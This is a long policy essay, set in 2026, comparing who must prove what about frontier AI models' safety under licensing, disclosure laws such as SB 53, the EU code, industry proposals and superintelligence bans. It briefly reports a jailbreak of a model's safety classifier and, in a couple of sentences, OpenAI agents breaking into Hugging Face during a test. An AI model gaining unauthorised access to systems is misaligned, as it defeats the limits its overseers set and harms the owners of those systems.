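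The scale is also only part of a standard of proof. It grades how serious a jailbreak is, but it doesn't set how sure officials must be or which level would justify taking a model away from the public. It doesn't assign the scoring to anyone independent, and the companies drafting it have their own products at stake. A complete rule might let Commerce suspend a model if an independent panel found it more likely than not that a jailbreak had reached CJS-3.

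### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days early and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get a model first. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities, so this process did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5.

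The Fable 5 order made the system look less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. An official had already told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, although OpenAI's wording suggests that it was only notified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. OpenAI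 called the arrangement a short-term step, and Altman said it was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

With Fable 5, the government had at least pointed to a particular jailbreak. But a source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The most powerful models therefore now needed something close to a licence by default.

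Ball criticised this as licensing with no published requirements. He thought the administration did not know what would satisfy it, and predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. Commerce cleared Fable 5 soon afterwards, so his prediction was too pessimistic, but his complaint about the missing standard still applied. NuScale could read the NRC's rules before it applied and plan its tests around them, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate without published rules.

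Ball accepts that the security concerns are legitimate, and he had raised them himself while working in the White House. He objects partly because a delay of weeks can be expensive, since developers recover much of what they spend on training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that developers need many real users to learn which safeguards work. That is a good argument for gradual release, but it doesn't show that everyone should have access from the start.

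### The same facts under three rules

| Rule | What Anthropic would have to show | What the government would have to show | Access during the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of access | That Fable 5 was safe, before the presumption applied | That the jailbreak justified this particular restriction | Allowed, except under a short emergency order |
| Licensing | That Fable 5 met a safety standard, before release | That an approved model needed new limits | Forbidden until approval, then allowed unless suspended |
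| Precautionary principle | That the safeguards were adequate, once there was credible evidence of serious danger | That such evidence existed, except under the strictest versions | The government could suspend it |

The presumption of access would help Anthropic only if a credible evaluator had found Fable 5 safe. The company's own opinion is weak support, but a government approval like the one Reuters' source described would be much stronger. Commerce would then have had to show that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere and that excluding foreigners would reduce the danger, and it did not publicly show either.

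Commerce's case against Mythos 5 was even weaker. Anthropic had already chosen who could use that model and had given it fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards offered those users little. If Commerce feared that Glasswing's foreign partners would misuse Mythos 5, it needed separate evidence for that claim.

A licensing authority would have examined Fable 5 before 9 June. Anthropic would have submitted the results of its thousands of hours of tests, and customers would have waited for a decision. The authority would have needed a standard that a developer could meet. If it had required a model that nobody could jailbreak, then according to Anthropic no company could have passed, and licensing would have become a ban. After licensing Fable 5, the authority would have had to justify any new limits it imposed in response to Amazon's report, as the NRC must for a licensed reactor.

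The precautionary principle most supports what Commerce did in the first few days. Under the European court's approach in *Pfizer*, officials could have suspended Fable 5 without conclusive proof, but would have needed adequate scientific evidence and a reasoned explanation. Amazon's report might have been enough if government experts had confirmed that the technique could enable serious attacks. Under the Wingspread Statement, the threat alone would have put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

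Even then, officials would have had to consider the danger of the suspension itself, because it also took Mythos 5 away from teams that protect critical infrastructure. A precautionary order could have limited Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for everyone and left Mythos 5 with its vetted users while Anthropic repaired the classifier.

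## Laws and proposals for AI, and where each puts the burden

When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no federal law set a safety standard for AI models or made anyone prove that a model met one. Some American states and the European Union have laws on who must show what, and company leaders, legislators and campaigners have proposed many more.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the government to justify limits on computing. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish safety information but lets them release models without approval. In the European Union, developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the European Commission can intervene if it disagrees.

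Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more say before AI models are released. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body, while Amodei wants a federal agency. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for rules on safety evidence before release and a power to stop a model.

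Other campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. They include the signatories of an October 2025 public statement and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has drafted a treaty.

| Who must show something | What | To what standard | What is allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, in Montana | That a restriction on computing is needed | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Lawful computing |
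| Large developers, in California | How they assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Honest disclosure, with no required level of safety | Release |
| Developers who follow the EU code | That a model's systemic risks are acceptable | Criteria the developer sets in advance, with a safety margin | No release until the developer finds the risks acceptable |
| The European Commission, if it wants to intervene | That a model needs changes or restrictions | "Serious and substantiated concern" for an order to reduce a risk | Release |
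| Developers, under Hassabis's proposal | That a model meets the body's standards | For the body to set | Release, while the scheme is voluntary |
| Developers, under Amodei's proposal | That a model passes safety tests | "High standards of safety", for the agency to define | No release before testing |
| Developers, under the Commons committee's proposal | That their safety claims are true | Limits on risk set by ministers | No release of high-risk systems before an assessment |
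| Supporters of superintelligence, under the 2025 statement | That it will be safe and that the public wants it | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | No development of superintelligence |
| Supporters of larger models, under MIRI's treaty | That larger training runs would be safe | No fixed test | Training below a limit on computing power |

### Montana's test for restrictions

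Under the Right to Compute Act, any restriction on owning or lawfully using computing resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest is compelling only if it is of the highest order in protecting the public and the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include acting against fraud and protecting children from people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

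NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), a technology industry group's testimony on a similar bill, calls this test strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. The government usually has to prove that its law passes. ALEC, an organisation that drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, says the New Hampshire bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

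The Act gives more protection than the presumption of access would, because it applies whether or not anyone has found the technology safe. Its definition of computing resources includes algorithms and machine learning, so an untested AI model gets the same protection as a spreadsheet.

The Act may even make testing harder to require, because it applies to any government "test" or "permit" that restricts the ordinary use of computing resources. If Montana made developers test a model for dangerous biological abilities before selling it, a developer could argue that the state must first show a compelling need for the test. The Environmental Protection Agency once faced the same circular problem with chemicals. Montana could reply that a test is the least restrictive way to prevent a catastrophe, but it would have to defend that claim.

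The Act imposes one safety duty. Anyone who uses certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, must write a reasonable risk management policy, but the Act requires this after they deploy the system. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut such systems down.

The Act is weaker than its wording suggests. It binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it could not have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department. It does not specify a remedy for someone whose rights the state violates. A later Montana legislature could amend it like any other statute.

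Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's bill went to "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still before a House committee in March 2026, and lawmakers have introduced a bill in South Carolina, according to the State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained*.

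### Disclosure without approval in California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people;
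- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, but it does not let the state stop a release, however bad the published results are. The developer therefore has to produce evidence but does not have to convince anyone. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

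The case for this lighter approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good safety standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, and government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

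This resembles testing before deciding, except that people use the technology during the test. That works badly if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

SB 53 also depends on how much detail companies put in their frameworks, since a company that promises only to "consider" biological risks leaves the state little to check. Ziosi and her co-authors say the choices California still has to make include the level of detail, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. They think the state must go beyond SB 53 by finding better ways to evaluate models and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

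One of their co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which has to comply with California's SB 53. The report discloses this. It also says the law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its central safety commitment works roughly like this:

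1. The developer identifies the serious risks a model might pose, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.
2. It sets criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, partly by defining levels of dangerous ability in advance.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risks.
4. It compares the results with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for error.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

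A developer following the code therefore carries the burden of proof, and missing evidence should count against release. But the developer writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

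If the Commission disagrees with a developer, it has to make its own case. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and if an evaluation gives it "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

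The EU divides the burden in a similar way for most chemicals. The European Commission is better placed than the EPA used to be, because it can examine an AI model without first showing that the model is dangerous. It also does not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely before it intervenes, because a well-supported concern can be enough.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI body that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. The industry would fund the AI body, the federal government would oversee it, and it would be voluntary at first.

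An industry-funded body could afford experts whom the government struggles to hire. The main American government centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). But FINRA is effective largely because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. While the AI scheme was voluntary, a developer could refuse the test or ignore a bad result, so the burden would fall only on companies that accepted it.

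A body that depends on developers' money may hesitate to hold up their products. Federal overseers could correct that if they had access to the test results and the power to change its decisions.

### Amodei's agency

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order against his company. He argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough and proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes his view that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed".

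Dario Amodei's proposal, as Goel describes it in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*, would require tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, and the model's ability to act on its own and to automate AI research. Government agencies or accredited independent bodies would carry them out.

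The comparison with aircraft suggests that inconclusive evidence should count against the developer, because an aircraft maker has to show the FAA that its design meets the safety standards. Blocking only models that fail a test is a different rule. Suppose testers have a week to find out whether a model can help someone design a virus, and they don't finish. The model stays off the market if it has to pass before release, but the developer may release it if the agency can block only models that fail. A law based on Amodei's proposal would have to specify which rule applies.

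OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, also provided for an evaluator, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that this evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI would therefore have accepted a duty to supply evidence but not to persuade an outsider.

#### The second proposal

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a more detailed outline for legislation. It would require the following, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

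- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors;
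- a power to stop training or deployment if a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept pace.

The first rule closes a gap in ordinary licensing, which usually starts when a company wants to sell something. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule covering only public release would not have applied.

The waiting period is an unusually narrow restriction. During it, the company could not use the model to build a more powerful one, but the wait would not by itself stop customers from using the model. The wait's value depends on what evaluators learn in that time. If they learn nothing, it delays the company by two or three months without making anyone safer.

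Anthropic has adopted a milder version of some of these rules. It plans to try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, InfoCom reports. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. These steps show that a company can bear some of the burden, though trying a 14-day wait would reveal little about how burdensome a 90-day rule would be.

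Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. This matters for the burden of proof because otherwise an approval based on incomplete tests could prevent a victim from winning compensation later.

#### Prospects in Congress

None of these American proposals was law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form any AI legislation would take. President Trump opposes strict rules and could veto a bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be very hard. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so on Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need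 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

Wiblin expects narrower measures, possibly including compulsory incident reports, to be easier to pass. These would increase developers' burden of production without requiring anyone's approval for a release.

### The Commons committee's regulator

No British law obliges AI developers to give AISI's expert testers access to their systems, so AISI relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.

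OpenAI's representative told the Commons committee that if AISI or an intelligence agency warned that a model was dangerous, the company would investigate at once and could halt a model it controlled. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These promises are useful, but they leave the burden of proof on agencies that have no right to inspect the model, and the company decides whether the evidence is convincing.

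The committee's report of 18 November proposes changing this. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the report recommends requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator could require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

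The committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the separate regulator would enforce the limits. This division is sensible because scientists can estimate how likely a loss is but have no special authority to decide how bad it would be.

A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would also require a new assessment. OpenAI's addition of always-on agents to Astra might qualify.

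The report's main weakness is that British rules would have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep an American service out of Britain, but it could do much less about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap and wants international rules alongside British ones.

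The government had not adopted the proposed regulator by early December. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four "guardrails", including human control and checks by independent experts. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government is asking AI companies for transparency and offering AISI's help with evaluation. The guardrails do not include a power to block a release. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI in 2027.

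### Bans on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

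The statement puts the burden on supporters of superintelligence to show both scientific agreement that it is controllable and public support for it, much as the 2015 gene-editing summit set two conditions. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was controllable, a reluctant public could keep the ban in place without giving a reason. This conflicts with the presumption of access, but the signatories can reply that the presumption was meant for choices people make for themselves, while a superintelligence might change the lives of people who never chose to use it.

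The statement does not define a measure for either condition or name anyone to decide whether it has been met. If 80 per cent of scientists thought a design was safe and the rest expected it to kill everyone, it is doubtful whether that would count as a broad consensus. Evidence of safety may also be hard to get, because researchers could test methods of control on weaker systems, but those tests might not show how a much more capable system would behave. A legislature that wanted a temporary ban would therefore need to specify what evidence would end it, or the ban might unintentionally become permanent.

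MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. Countries would monitor large groups of AI chips so that nobody could break the limit in secret, and would restrict research into training powerful AI with less computing power. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

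A limit on computing power is much easier to check than a ban on "superintelligence", because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily measure intelligence. But the limit also covers many systems that are not superintelligent. A company could not train a large model just to predict the weather unless the rules made an exception. MIRI accepts such losses because it thinks one mistake could kill everyone, so its treaty is worthwhile only if that danger is realistic and a narrower rule would not prevent it.

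#### Bills in Britain and the United States

In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities.

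The 2025 statement would ban superintelligence because of its capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. The British definition covers only systems that could cause serious damage, so somebody may have to show that a system could do so before the ban applies to it. The bill would partly avoid this difficulty by monitoring and restricting "precursors" to superintelligence.

The capabilities defined in ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* include an AI system's ability to independently gain unauthorised access to computer systems. OpenAI's agents did something very close to that at Hugging Face, so the bill might affect existing models as well as future ones, depending on how officials applied the definition. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's support.

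U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Mondaq reports that it would ban superintelligence and suspend the development of advanced AI more generally until the country has safety rules. Common Dreams describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. If so, no scientific evidence could end it, though Congress could repeal it. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which is very unlikely.

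Amodei considers a ban or a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down. The argument about authoritarian states is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which would bind China too, than against a ban in one country. It would still be a serious objection if governments could not verify each other's compliance.

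### Waiting for proof of harm

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, which is a good reason to make them produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that if a government can regulate only after it has strong evidence of harm, a company benefits from not looking for such evidence or from keeping it private.

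They compare this with the tobacco industry, which for decades answered evidence of harm by promoting doubt and calling for more research. The original Toxic Substances Control Act gave chemical companies a similar reason not to test.

Casper and his co-authors accept evidence as a basis for policy but object to demanding the same strength of evidence for every rule. They list 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence, including independent assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

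Disclosure laws can produce a milder form of the same problem, because a company that must publish its test results may prefer to run fewer tests. SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework for assessing risks, though the company writes its own. Letting a regulator choose some of the tests would further reduce the incentive to test less.

This argument supports a duty to produce evidence but does not show who should win if the evidence is inconclusive. That depends on the stakes. If the likely harm is only many poor-quality essays, for example, it makes more sense to allow the release and correct the problem later.

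Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues for more freedom to release models because he thinks experiments are the best way to discover AI's benefits and flaws. He wants Congress to stop states from enforcing laws that treat "the smallest possibility of existential disaster" as a reason for extreme precaution. Such a possibility would be a poor reason for strict rules if nobody could support it with evidence.

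But Frazier also says that good experiments tolerate errors that are "small and diverse". A catastrophic cyberattack would be a large error, and many companies using the same faulty model would make similar errors. His argument works well for an AI tutor that sometimes explains fractions badly. For the dangers covered by Amodei's tests, it supports experimenting with a few users first.

### Whether one agency can license a general technology

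Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the government's handling of Fable 5, has argued that a single licensing body is a bad fit for a general technology. An aviation agency can ask whether an aircraft flies safely, but people may use the same AI model to write software and to discuss a patient's symptoms, and no one agency understands every field in which they might use it. An agency that tried to assess a model in all of them could take years and still miss the most important danger.

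Amodei's proposal partly avoids this objection because the tests would cover only four kinds of danger. A medical regulator could still judge a model that a hospital wanted to use for diagnosis, and a bank regulator could judge one that approved loans. The AI agency would look for abilities that could cause a disaster regardless of the customer's industry. It might overlook another kind of danger, so it would need the power to add tests, and that power would need limits.

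Ball also objects that licensing concentrates power. Officials who decide which models people may use could favour a friendly company or punish one that criticises the president. He has raised a related worry about the 2025 statement. Showing that a superintelligence is safe might require building one, and whichever institution had the exclusive right to do so would be extremely powerful.

The American government's treatment of GPT-5.6 gives the first of these worries some support. Officials influenced who could use the new model although no law required a license or set out what OpenAI had to prove. But a good licensing law could limit officials' discretion by publishing the standard in advance, requiring written reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Licensing several independent testers would also prevent one office from controlling all the evidence. These protections make abuse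 harder, but a government that ignores legal limits could still misuse a licensing agency, and would find it more useful than a disclosure law.

In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed a lighter alternative. Large developers would disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, and developers of widely used models would publish how they intend the models to behave. Courts would hold companies liable for harm under existing common law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball made the proposal before he joined OpenAI.

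Under Ball's plan, a developer could release a model without proving it safe, and an injured person would usually have to prove the company responsible afterwards. The plan has the same weakness as Max More's reliance on the common law. If a model helped an unknown attacker start an epidemic, the victims might never learn which model the attacker had used, and no company could compensate all of them.

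### Whether licensing would protect large companies

Requiring approval can also harm competition. If a full safety review cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the review, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The delay would also hurt the start-up more, because a large company can sell its older models during the review and the start-up may have nothing else to sell.

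Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, warn that without start-ups, "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which profits when the start-ups it funds succeed, but the concern does not depend on their motives. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes a similar point about OpenAI, which now supports compulsory rules and could afford expensive independent tests much more easily than a small rival.

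The usual reply is to exempt small developers. SB 53 does this partly by revenue, which protects start-ups but could also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power tracks the danger more closely, since few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI argues that the rules should focus on the largest AI companies, and TechRadar accepts that this could be right even though OpenAI has a stake in the outcome.

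A threshold does not help a start-up whose first large model crosses it. The government could pay for that company's tests or charge each developer according to its revenue. The company would still have to prove its model safe, but the cost would not put it out of business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly fees are an example to avoid, because applicants pay more when a review is slow.

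Delay would still burden companies even with public funding. An agency could reduce that burden by publishing its tests early, so that a start-up could prepare for them while training its model, and by allowing limited use during the review. It could also accept results from another country's testers. If an American and a British agency each required the same 60-day study, a company that had to complete them one after the other would wait 120 days, and the second study might add very little.
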